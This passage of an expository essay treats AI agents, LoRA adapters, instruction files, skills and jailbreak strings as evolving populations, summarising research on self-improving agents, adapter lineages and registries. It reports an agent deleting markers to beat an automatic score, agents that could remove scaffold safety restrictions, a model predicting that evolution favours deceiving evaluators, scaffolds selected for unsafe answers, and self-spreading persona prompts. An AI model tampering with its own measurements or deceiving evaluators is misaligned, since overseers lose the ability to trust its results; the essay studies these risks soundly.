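The original system had several fixed parts, including the step in which o1 proposes the improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, is their follow-up. It combines the part that solves tasks and the part that writes improvements in one program, all of which the agent can edit. This matters most outside coding, since an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't automatically get better at editing software. On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the original system. They also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for robots, where the original did poorly unless someone adapted it by hand.

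Some of the evolved agents added a permanent memory or a way to track their own performance. The researchers moved agents evolved on papers and robots to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing improved agents there, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that writes improvements. A lineage can therefore pass on a better way of generating variation, separately from the skills it was selected for. The researchers stress that their results don't show unlimited or accelerating improvement. The base models stayed frozen, people set the tests, and the rule for choosing parents was fixed in the main experiments.

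Other successors changed how parents are chosen. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its clade does, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Live-SWE-Agent has no population and resembles Arthur's single lock more than the archive.

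An agent that can edit its scaffold can also delete the safety restrictions written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore puts every safeguard in parts that the agent cannot change, such as the sandbox and the check on which files it may edit, and recommends that others do the same. The markers in the tool-use experiment did not have this protection.

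### AgentBreeder: selecting for safety or against it

Scaffolds can also be selected for safety. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) evolved scaffolds in which several copies of a model work together, for instance by debating an answer. They began with seven human-designed scaffolds, all running on GPT-4o mini. In each generation, the program scored the scaffolds for capability and safety and grouped those with similar code. From each group it kept the *Pareto front*, the scaffolds that no other in the group could beat on one score without losing on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made ten new scaffolds, each by altering one of these or combining two.

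In the "blue" setting, the program selected for both capability and safety for 20 generations. Rosser and Foerster report an average relative gain of 79.4 per cent on one safety benchmark, across three runs that used different capability tests. The best of the original scaffolds answered 40.8 per cent of the harmful prompts safely, and the scaffolds chosen from the three runs answered 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2 per cent safely.

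Some of the safety gains came with lower scores on other tests. The scaffold that scored 86.0 per cent on safety scored 62 on its reading test, where the best original scored 78. The researchers left out scaffolds that had come to refuse nearly everything. One of these reached 95.2 per cent on safety but scored 49.6 on a separate test of helpfulness, where the originals all scored above 85.

In the "red" setting, the program rewarded capability and unsafe answers for ten generations. The most harmful evolved scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6 per cent of the prompts, compared with 76.8 per cent for the worst original. Rosser and Foerster take this as a sign that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but the evidence is weak because the originals' scores varied a great deal between the two settings. In the blue tests, one original answered only 18 per cent of prompts safely,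 which would make it as harmful as any scaffold the red runs produced.

The two settings also differed in how variation arose. In the blue setting, the rewriting model received instructions for making scaffolds safer, so both directed variation and selection pushed towards safety. In the red setting, nobody asked the model for unsafe scaffolds, so any increase in harm had to come from selection or chance. This may partly explain why the blue gains were so much larger.

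### Is directed variation still Darwinian?

The archive qualifies as a Darwinian population under Lewontin's conditions because its agents differ, children inherit most of their parent's code, and agents that score well have more children. Lewontin's conditions allow directed variation, but it does change how a population behaves over time. Two mathematical papers from 2026 are about this effect.

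Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the standard biological model and replaces its mutations. DNA mutations are small and can reverse, so a population may settle into a balance. Harris assumes that AI programs design successors that can be very different from themselves and that no program ever recurs, so the possible designs form an endless tree. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and people decide how much computing power its descendants receive. The programs don't communicate or adjust their designs in response to one another. The population then follows

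yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the number of copies of program *m* in generation *t*, fₘ is the number of offspring each copy gets, and Qₙₘ is the probability that an offspring of *m* is program *n*. If three copies of *m* each have two offspring, and each offspring has a 0.25 chance of being *n*, they produce an expected 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 copies of *n*. People control *f*, but *Q* depends only on the programs.

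In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if every program designs a worse one. If we apply Price's equation to fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its average. This can't be negative, so any decline must come from the rewriting term.

In the long run, a program's success depends on what Harris calls its *lineage exponent*, roughly the average growth rate of its descendants over many generations. Suppose program A has four offspring, but every later member of its line has one. Program B has one offspring, and every later member of its line has two. After ten generations, A has four descendants and B has 512. This is a reason to keep agents with mediocre scores in an archive, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine focuses on descendants for a similar reason.

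Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if two more conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a small fixed chance, η, of founding a line of identical descendants. He calls the second condition *η-locking*. A locked line at the maximum grows as fast as any line can, and bad edits can't undo it. Evolution stopped in Hintze's experiments when all copying became perfect, but in Harris's model a little perfect copying preserves the gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also preserves gains, because a good agent remains available however badly its children turn out.

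The model doesn't describe that system exactly. An agent's chance of reproducing there depends on how many children it already has and on which other agents are in the archive, and hyperagents can read the whole archive when they design their successors.

Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness an AI gets from its real ability, evolution will favour both deception and ability. He tentatively suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. But the agent that deleted the markers beat an automatic score, so an objective test helps only if the agent can't interfere with the measurement.

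The second paper, by Lo and Zhao (2026), *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares the speed of three kinds of evolution. In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, the first with probability *p*. An individual takes an action that suits the first state with probability *f*, and otherwise one that suits the second. Only those whose action suits the state reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*, because one that always bets on the commoner state dies out the first time the other occurs. Lo and Zhao measure the growth lost by having the wrong *f* as

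R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

and call it *growth regret*. If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, R is about 0.19, which means that the lineage grows by about 18 per cent less per generation than a perfectly adapted one. At an *f* of 0.7, the loss is under 3 per cent.

They then ask how quickly R shrinks after the environment changes. In their Darwinian case, *f* is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only as better-suited lineages spread, which can take an extremely long time if those lineages are rare at first. In the Lamarckian case, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed case, individuals also generate variants of themselves, choosing how many to try, then test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. More variants always help, but for hard problems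 the benefit levels off.

Lo and Zhao use "Darwinian" more narrowly than Lewontin, whose conditions all three populations can meet. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closest to their third case, though its researchers, not its agents, decided how many variants to produce. A single number *f* is also a very simple way to represent a program's code. Lo and Zhao's most relevant result is that if agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, more search only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps rising. Selection on real outcomes can correct this eventually, but perhaps slowly.

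### Breeding programme or ecosystem?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish *breeder scenarios*, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in an open environment with no one in charge. In a 2026 article, they argued that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They included the Darwin Gödel Machine because its search improves the system's own coding ability as well as its benchmark scores.

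The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that scores on them largely decide which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment. He compares the system to a corn breeder, and only Tierra to bacteria under antibiotics.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle guides what to do, but it doesn't settle how close this system is to an ecosystem.

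On that point, Boudry seems right about the published system. Its researchers chose the tests, wrote the rule for picking parents and ran everything in sandboxes. Müller and colleagues are right that the agents took over some of the work of producing variation, but a breeder can allow that and still control selection. The agent that deleted the markers better supports their side. People had chosen that test too, but the agent changed the code that the measurement depended on, whereas a corn plant can't tamper with the breeder's scales. The researchers noticed, however, and keeping the measurement out of the agent's reach would have prevented the tampering.

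Boudry's answer also depends on people continuing to set the tests. *Hyperagents* already reports preliminary attempts to let the system improve its own rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version of the original system could evolve its tasks along with its agents. People would then no longer choose the benchmarks directly.

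## LoRA adapters: small weight files that depend on a base model

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a base model. A LoRA adapter also leaves the model's file unchanged, but it changes the computation inside the model.

### The formula and the costs

An adapted model computes with a table W of the base model's weights plus the product of two thin tables, B and A. The full formula also has a fixed scaling number *s*:

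W′ = W + sBA

W stays frozen during training, and only B and A change.

The width of the thin tables is called the rank. In the earlier example, where W is 4,096 by 4,096, raising the rank from 8 to 16 doubles the adapter to 131,072 numbers, which is only 0.78 per cent of the 16,777,216 in W. The product of B and A has the same dimensions as W, so an adapter can change every number in the table, but not independently. Changing one number in A, for example, shifts a whole column of W′.

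Different files can also have the same effect. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product unchanged. The genetic code has a similar redundancy, since several DNA triplets specify the same amino acid.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced the method and compared it with retraining all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3. The method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but GPU memory use only by a factor of three, since the computer still has to hold and run the frozen model.

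The savings in storage are much larger. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a base model takes up tens of gigabytes and an adapter tens of megabytes. At ten megabytes a second, a 50-megabyte adapter downloads in five seconds and a 15-gigabyte model in 25 minutes.

Training requirements vary more. Liu, Je and colleagues trained useful adapters on only 100 examples each in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Creus Castanyer and colleagues needed about 61 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors to train a single adapter with reinforcement learning. Even that costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that the largest models cost, although an adapter gets most of its abilities from a base model that somebody else paid to train.

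### Copying, further training and merging

Copying an adapter file, like copying a whole model, produces an exact replica and so creates no variation. New versions come mostly from training. A user can train somebody else's adapter on more examples, and the new version starts from its parent's weights and inherits what the parent learned. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is Lamarckian inheritance.

Merging gives an adapter two or more parents. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

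W′ = W + α₁s₁B₁A₁ + α₂s₂B₂A₂ + …

The person merging chooses the weights α₁, α₂ and so on. If both weights are 0.5, the result has half of each parent's change.

Merging adapters by weighted sum resembles sexual reproduction, except that it blends the parents. In sexual reproduction, a child inherits a gene variant whole or not at all. Many of Darwin's contemporaries thought heredity worked by blending, and critics pointed out that this would dilute any new improvement. A useful change in an adapter keeps only about 3 per cent of its original strength after five half-and-half merges with unrelated adapters, unless someone raises the weights to compensate.

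Merging two adapters by averaging their files number by number can also erase their effect. Suppose one file contains B and A, and another contains −B and −A. Both have the same effect, because the minus signs cancel in the product, but their average is a file of zeros. Averaging the products avoids this, but the sum of two rank-16 changes can have rank 32, so an exact merge may need a larger file than either parent. Users often add the result permanently to W instead, which produces a whole model the same size as the base.

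### When merging works

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The adapters covered mathematics, code, medicine and general language tasks. The table gives scores on a set of school mathematics problems and a set of programming problems.

| Version of the model | Mathematics | Programming |
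|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four adapters at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four adapters at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES merging | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| Mathematics adapter at −0.5, others at full strength | 67.2% | 55.5% |

TIES drops the smallest changes and, where adapters push a number in opposite directions, keeps only the dominant direction.

Merging the adapters at full strength did a lot of damage, possibly because each was trained without the others. If two adapters have each learned to raise an output by the one unit it lacks, together they raise it by two. Halving both corrects this, but it also weakens any skill that only one of them has.

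Even the best merges only matched the base model at mathematics, and all of them were worse at programming. This was partly because none of the adapters clearly improved the mathematics score on its own, and the mathematics adapter lowered it by 4.7 points. Aharon and colleagues searched for the best weight for that adapter and got −0.5, which means subtracting half of its changes to the base model.

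Liu and colleagues tested merging on a larger scale. They collected 958 user-made adapters for the same base model and tried them on 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task. After the researchers tuned each adapter's strength, individual adapters often outperformed the base model by a few per cent. Few outperformed a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples, and merging old adapters with the new one added little.

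The choice of old adapters for the merge also hardly mattered, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging mainly keeps the new adapter from fitting its few examples too closely. If random numbers can replace a parent, the merged adapter probably inherits nothing specific from that parent. But merging did pass on useful skills when the researchers built a pool of adapters closely related to the test tasks.

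### Evolving adapters on a frozen base

Creus Castanyer and colleagues put adapters under selection directly. Their population consisted of four "teachers" and four "students" that shared one frozen base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Teachers wrote programming problems, students tried to solve them, and a program ran the code to check the answers. A teacher got more reward the more often its student failed, but none if the student never succeeded, which discouraged impossible problems.

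Every ten training steps, the system replaced the lowest-rated adapter in each group with a child of highly rated ones. Some children were mutated copies of one parent, made, for example, by adding random noise to a third of its layers. Others had two parents, and one method took each layer whole from one parent or the other. That is closer to genetic inheritance than a weighted sum of the parents is, and it avoids dilution.

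They compared the population with a single adapter that set problems for itself. The single adapter's problems became easier, and by step 100 one of them was a program that multiplied a number by three. The population's problems became more complex. On a test of recent competition problems, the population averaged 27.0 per cent and the single adapter 17.3. The gaps on two other coding tests were under two points.

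It is unclear how much of this came from selection. A version with one teacher and one student, which had no population to select from, beat the single adapter on most tests. The researchers think separating the two roles was the main cause. They also acknowledge that mutation and merging only rearrange what adapters have learned, and that new behaviour comes from training. A new child took 10 to 20 steps to recover its parent's performance, so the next cull could come before it had caught up.

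The experiment shows that training a population of adapters is practical. Because all eight adapters shared one base model, training them took about 80 hours, compared with 61 for one adapter. By contrast, Hintze would have needed years on one consumer graphics card to produce one generation of 100 much smaller models.

*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) examines a design similar to *PopuLoRA*'s, in which mutated copies of the best adapters replace the worst. According to the paper, the existing evidence that such cycles help text models is thin.

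### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most adapters exist outside experiments like these. Users upload them to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the site's records for 1.86 million models and linked each one to the parent its uploader had named, if any. They distinguished four kinds of derivative: fine-tuned models, adapters, merges, and quantisations (copies that store the weights less precisely to save space).

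One of the families starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. The original had 18 children, 5 of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantisations. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. This seems typical, because Laufer and colleagues report that adapters and quantisations are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have offspring. They also found merges were rare.

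They therefore restricted their study of resemblance to fine-tuned models. The records contain 191,072 links from parent to fine-tuned child, 40,922 from grandparent to grandchild, and 10,965 that span three generations. They also contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, or roughly 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model. Most family trees are therefore wide and shallow, with thousands of children fine-tuned from a few popular models, though some lines reach nearly 40 generations.

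Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the descriptions attached to the models, such as tags for licence, language and task. Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, as Lewontin's heredity condition requires. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If children differed from their parent only through random mutations, they would resemble their parent more than each other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations are frequent and mostly go in the same direction.

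This is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because it comes from tags rather than weights. Siblings share a tag that names their parent, and fine-tuning software writes parts of many descriptions automatically. Either could make siblings look alike even if their weights had little in common.

The licence differed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually changing from a restrictive company licence, such as Google's for its Gemma models, to a more permissive one, such as MIT. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and more of them listed only English. The average parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's.

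Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits. In Price's equation, however, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. Selection would mean, for example, that models with permissive licences had more children, which a comparison of parents with children can't measure.

Selection could favour longer documentation. Models with a DOI, a permanent identifier used in academic citations, had 29 times as many downloads as those without one. Careful documentation may attract users, but popular models may also be more likely to get a DOI.

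### How many are ever copied or modified

Downloads are concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that the 200 most popular models, 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. A later Hugging Face report, summarised in news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), counted 2.96 million models, of which 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 downloads ever. In the spring report that share was about half, so the two reports probably counted differently.

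*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 5 per cent of adapters accounted for 53.5 per cent of uses in data from image-generation services. More than 99.8 per cent of possible pairs of adapters never appeared in the same request.

A download is a copy, but it rarely leads to a new version. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025 and found that 7 per cent went to models at least two derivations removed from an original.

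The versions of a model that people copy most may seldom have descendants. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes models produced by evolutionary merging. By April 2026, their official files had about 33,000 downloads, while third-party versions, mostly quantisations, had about 63,600. Similarly, growers propagate seedless bananas everywhere from cuttings, although the plants almost never produce seed.

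The family trees give a rough upper limit on how many files become parents. Every fine-tuned model that was fine-tuned again is the middle link in at least one of the 40,922 grandparent chains, so at most 21 per cent of the 191,072 fine-tuned models have a recorded fine-tuned child. The true share must be lower if any had several. Adapters have offspring less often, so probably well under a fifth of them have any recorded offspring.

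Unrecorded descent could change this estimate. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that naming a base model on Hugging Face is optional, that nobody checks the name given, and that many uploaders leave it out. The paper proposes identifying a model's parents by comparing samples of the weights, which can also show roughly how much each parent contributed to a merge. The method would still miss modifications that people keep on their own computers.

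### When the base model changes

Training chooses B and A to correct the errors of one particular W. When the developer replaces W with a new version, the same correction may no longer help. If the new tables have different dimensions, B and A don't fit and the adapter won't load. If the dimensions are the same, the adapter loads without an error, and the user may not notice if it works badly.

One of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues considered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, which has tables of the same shape. Adding it to their four-adapter merge lowered the mathematics score from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent. (The 61.5 comes from a rerun and is slightly higher than the score in the table above.) A quick comparison of the model's outputs on ten short prompts didn't reveal the problem.

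They blame the wrong base, but the size of this adapter's changes could also explain the harm. Its changes were nearly three times as large as those of the largest of the other four adapters, and large changes may do harm in a merge on any base. Testing the same adapter on Llama 3 would help separate the two explanations.

Mismatches of this kind are easy to find. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and sampled 40 results for each. Only 6 of the 80 adapters listed the right base and made more than a negligible change. Of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded, 26 listed a different base, almost always version 0.1 or 0.2. Most of these adapters should work on the version their makers used.

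The Mistral sample suggests that when a new version of a base model comes out, the old version and its adapters remain available, but the adapters don't move to the new version. Over time, a growing share of adapters fits models that fewer people use. Base models change every few months, as the release dates of frontier models showed, and an adapter can't be adjusted gradually to fit a new one.

Someone can carry a skill over to a new base model by training a new adapter for it on the old training data. The new adapter inherits the data and the method but none of the weights, much like a company's successor model that shares only a training recipe with its predecessor. This requires the old data, and Liu and colleagues note that people who reuse public adapters usually don't have it.

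### Is an adapter like a parasite?

Parasites often depend on one host species and die out with it, and adapters are similarly specialised. In the image services, 89.8 per cent of adapters ran on at most two base models, and only five ran on 18 or more. Adding an adapter also made responses 66.1 per cent slower, which is a burden on the operator and the user but not on the model.

A virus needs its host's machinery both to take effect and to copy itself, whereas an adapter needs its base model only to take effect, because file servers and people copy it. People can therefore still copy an adapter after its base model is lost, but they no longer have a reason to. Parasites also usually evolve faster than their hosts, which helps them keep up when a host changes. Adapters could in principle evolve much faster than base models, but few ever have a modified descendant.

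Users also install adapters on purpose, so the relationship is often closer to mutualism, in which both partners benefit. A large stock of derivatives may attract users to a base model. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. If these derivatives bring in more users, Alibaba has a reason to keep releasing Qwen models, and perhaps to keep new versions compatible with old adapters.

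Some viruses, including HIV, insert their genes into the host's DNA, and the cell then copies them along with its own. Permanently merging an adapter into W has a similar result. The adapter no longer exists as a separate file, but every copy, quantisation and fine-tuned descendant of the combined model carries its changes.

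## Instruction files, skills and jailbreak strings: text that users pass on

Few adapters have modified descendants, partly because nobody can edit their numbers by hand. But a user who dislikes one line of an instruction file or a skill can rewrite it in seconds and pass on the new version. These files also spread among many people without an experimenter choosing which versions to copy, so they seem the artifacts most likely to evolve outside a laboratory. In practice, people edit some of these texts heavily and copy others widely, but there is little sign that they often do both to the same text.

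### Instruction files: much editing, little copying

Many software projects now keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests and format the code. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, and AGENTS.md is an open format for any agent. An early count, *Agent READMEs* (2025), found 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 projects.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a fuller census, taken in October 2026, of 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars (the site's equivalent of likes). Of these, 26.3 per cent had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both, as did 59.6 per cent of the 89 projects with the most stars. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words.

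Projects rarely copy these instructions from one another. Only 1.0 per cent of the instruction sets were near-duplicates of another owner's, and 3.4 per cent shared a paragraph word for word with those of at least two other owners. About half of that 3.4 per cent contained text that a program had inserted. Of the remaining 104 projects, 32 had the same set of behavioural guidelines for agents.

Much of the resemblance between files comes from a common source. Claude Code has a command that drafts the file, and the draft's standard opening line survived in 11.5 per cent of the sets. Counting traces of other drafting commands raises this to 15.8 per cent. Some programming tools also write their own block of text into the file. Two projects that use the same command have similar files because both descend from one template, even if neither team has seen the other's. The resulting family tree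 is wide and shallow, like those of popular base models on Hugging Face.

Developers had edited 81.8 per cent of the sets of files since creating them, and files that began as a template were edited about as often as the rest. Zarzycki counted 106,279 recorded changes, about 18 per project, and 24.5 per cent of the changes carried an AI agent's signature. But these edits stay within the project. Each file changes in place and leaves no offspring, so it is closer to Arthur's single lock than to a member of a population.

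The census may understate copying because it excluded forks, which duplicate a whole project along with its instructions, and covered only popular projects. The share of files with traces of a template fell from 17.1 per cent in the least popular group to 9.4 per cent in the most popular, so less popular projects may also borrow more from one another.

The name of the instruction file has spread far better than its contents, probably because a shared name works for every project, whereas another project's build commands are useless. Among projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025, 73.7 per cent started with CLAUDE.md. Among those that adopted them from May 2026, only 17.1 per cent did, and the rest started with AGENTS.md. Where a project has both, one usually points to the other. Matthewson asked for the members of a paradigm population to be exchangeable, but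 most instruction files can't take each other's place, so they hardly compete.

### Skills: many downloads, few recorded offspring

Skills are more interchangeable, because people write them for others to install. There are also far more of them. In January 2026, three months after Claude Code introduced skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 73,193 from the SkillsMP registry. By 6 June the same registry listed 1,640,440, about 22 times as many, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). SkillsMP automatically indexes public skill files on GitHub, so the total is a poor measure of how many people use them.

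Of the skills counted in June, 1,434,046 could be downloaded. The rest had dead links, had become private or were otherwise unavailable. Only 0.52 per cent of the downloaded files were identical to another file. Descent with modification is still possible, since a copy with one changed word would count as different. A smaller registry, skills.sh, contains mirrors and duplicates. *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders there in July, from 1,133 repositories, or about 50 per repository.

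ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has the most detailed records. OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tracked its skills. The registry grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. The June listings had 62 million downloads in total. The top tenth of listings received 46.9 per cent of these, and the top hundredth 21.4 per cent.

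That is concentrated, but much less so than on Hugging Face. The median skill had 515 downloads, which seems high given that 77.9 per cent of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Automated programs may have made many of the downloads.

Only 41.3 per cent of the skills had been revised since their first version. Of the June listings, 97.5 per cent were still there 22 days later. If listings kept disappearing at that rate, half would remain after about 20 months, though a skill can stay listed long after its author has lost interest. The registry has therefore changed mostly by adding skills rather than replacing old ones with better ones.

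Skills may compete more strongly once people install them. Installing a skill copies its folder to the agent's computer and permanently adds its description to the agent's system prompt. According to *@skills*, a description takes 50 to 280 tokens. An agent with hundreds of skills would have little room left for anything else, so users have a reason to choose between them.

Each download makes a copy, but that copy becomes a parent only if the user alters it and publishes the result. ClawHub's records, as Xiong and Zhang describe them, link each skill to its owner and its earlier versions, but not to other skills that its author borrowed from. The records can show which skills people copy most, but not whether later skills inherit anything from those skills.

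Tool configurations also get copied along with the rest of a project, even when they name abandoned servers. Many list servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an agent to call outside programs. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 8,401 valid projects from six online markets and classed over half as low-value or abandoned. Client programs are slow to adapt too. Many still used an old connection method after it was no longer recommended, and 27.9 per cent had adopted the new one.

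### Are the popular ones any better?

People may install a skill because it works, has an appealing description, or is at the top of a list. skills.sh ranks skills by number of installs, which gives an early leader an advantage whatever its quality.

Xiong and Zhang tested whether any of seven features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, predicted which ClawHub skills would stay listed. None did so reliably. Among all the June listings, skills with more downloads were somewhat more likely to remain in July, but among those created by 20 March, they were less likely to. After adjusting for age, an increase of one standard deviation in log downloads roughly halved the odds of remaining. Staying listed isn't the same as being useful, but the pattern would presumably be more consistent if the registry steadily dropped its worst skills.

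Controlled tests of instruction files give little support to the idea that good wording drives success. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich gave agents real Python tasks and found that AGENTS.md files tended to lower their success rate while raising costs by over 20 per cent. Zarzycki describes the results of such tests as mixed. In one, random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. In another, most of the benefit of skills came from rules that named concrete commands or file paths.

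If random rules do as well as chosen ones, differences between files hardly affect an agent's performance, and selection for performance has little to act on. These tests compare files with no files, or one type of rule with another. A test of whether selection favours useful skills would need to compare heavily installed skills with rarely installed ones that do the same job. Some files may also be useful in ways that benchmarks don't measure, such as keeping an agent from breaking a team's conventions.

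### Malicious skills

A malicious skill spreads if it looks useful, so its success depends more on its description than on what it does. Many skills could do harm. Xiong and Zhang found signs that 58 per cent of the readable skills on ClawHub run commands on the user's computer and 57 per cent use the network, though most legitimate skills also need these abilities.

The share of skills labelled malicious depends heavily on the scanner. ClawHub runs three automatic scanners. One of them, VirusTotal, labelled 210 skills malicious, about 0.3 per cent, and 4,643 suspicious, about 7 per cent. Another, based on a language model, labelled 22,862 suspicious and just one malicious. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged, at least one scanner flagged 39 per cent, but all three flagged only 0.7 per cent.

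To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They marked any skill with a definite problem that deserved a human check, malicious or not. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 per cent of the skills that the reviewers marked. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would still have marked about 24 per cent. The 180 skills came from only 276 with complete records, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

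It is even less clear how long malicious skills last. Between June and July, 1,601 listings disappeared from ClawHub, but the July crawl did not record why. The registry may have removed some of the older popular skills that disappeared because they were malicious, or their authors may have withdrawn them. Removals have also become harder to trace, because the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline during the research.

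### Jailbreak strings

Selection on jailbreak strings should be much stronger, because users can tell at once whether one works and have little reason to share one that doesn't. Many variants circulate because strings are easy to reword, and some differ only slightly. When a developer fixes a weakness, the strings that depended on it stop working, but those that exploit other weaknesses survive, and occasionally a reworded version of a blocked string does too. Old strings can also keep working on older models that people still run. A developer's fix therefore changes the environment for the whole population of strings, much as a new drug does for bacteria.

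### Persona prompts

People also pass on text that doesn't help them with any task. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes an example based on hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From about April 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a named persona. These personas wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and spirals, and their users posted the text online.

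Users kept the personas going with two kinds of text. "Seeds" are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Users wrote and tested them, then posted them for others to try. "Spores" are longer records of a particular persona that let it continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most users kept their spores private, but some spread them widely.

Personas also drew users into larger projects, such as websites and manifestos. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, this happened in about 30 per cent of cases. The paper quotes a Reddit user who joked that people were being used as "copy and paste bots", which is accurate in one respect, since these texts are host-copied reproducers whose hosts are people.

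Lopez calls the personas parasites when they harm their users, for example by reinforcing false beliefs. A commenter on the essay objected that this leaves out why people spread the texts. The commenter argued that users who believe a sentient being needs their help will naturally post its messages, just as Christians distribute Bibles because they believe what the Bible says. Lopez replied that a willing or even happy host can still have a parasite.

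A text can reproduce because people copy it out of sincere belief, so the two views are compatible. But the commenter is right that calling something a replicator doesn't explain which texts people will copy, and that explaining this requires some psychology. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* similarly examines what the comparison with parasites predicts.

It is harder to tell whether the personas inherit anything. Lopez tried several seeds on ChatGPT 5, a model that users considered less prone to such behaviour, and about half of them produced a persona of the right type. The test did not show how often the model would behave this way without a seed, or whether different seeds produce different personas, each resembling the one that wrote it. If every seed produces much the same spiral-loving character, the seeds only trigger something already in the model, and the personas would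 not meet Lewontin's heredity condition.

Lopez suspects that the main themes arose independently in most cases, partly because users were upset to find that others had the same "insights" and assumed they had been stolen. The timing fits either independent origin or copying. There were almost no cases before January 2025, a trickle until March and then a surge, which Lopez links to a ChatGPT update on 27 March. Interest fell in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired GPT-4o, the model behind most cases. An update that made the model more inclined to such personas would explain the surge and the decline, but spread from person to person would also produce a trickle followed by a surge. Lopez does not settle which explanation is right.

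### The same themes without any copying

An experiment with AI agents shows that a model can produce much of the resemblance by itself. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an evolutionary algorithm to create texts that agents would adopt and pass on to other agents. Kimi K2.5, an open model, wrote the original texts and all the variations, and each generation descended from the texts that spread best. The evolved texts were full of themes that Lopez describes, whatever message they were meant to carry.

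The researchers then asked Kimi for a new set of texts and did not select among them. The table shows how many texts in each set contained each theme.

| Theme | Fresh texts, no selection | Evolved texts |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical jargon | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 79% |
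| A coming unity | 50% | 14% |

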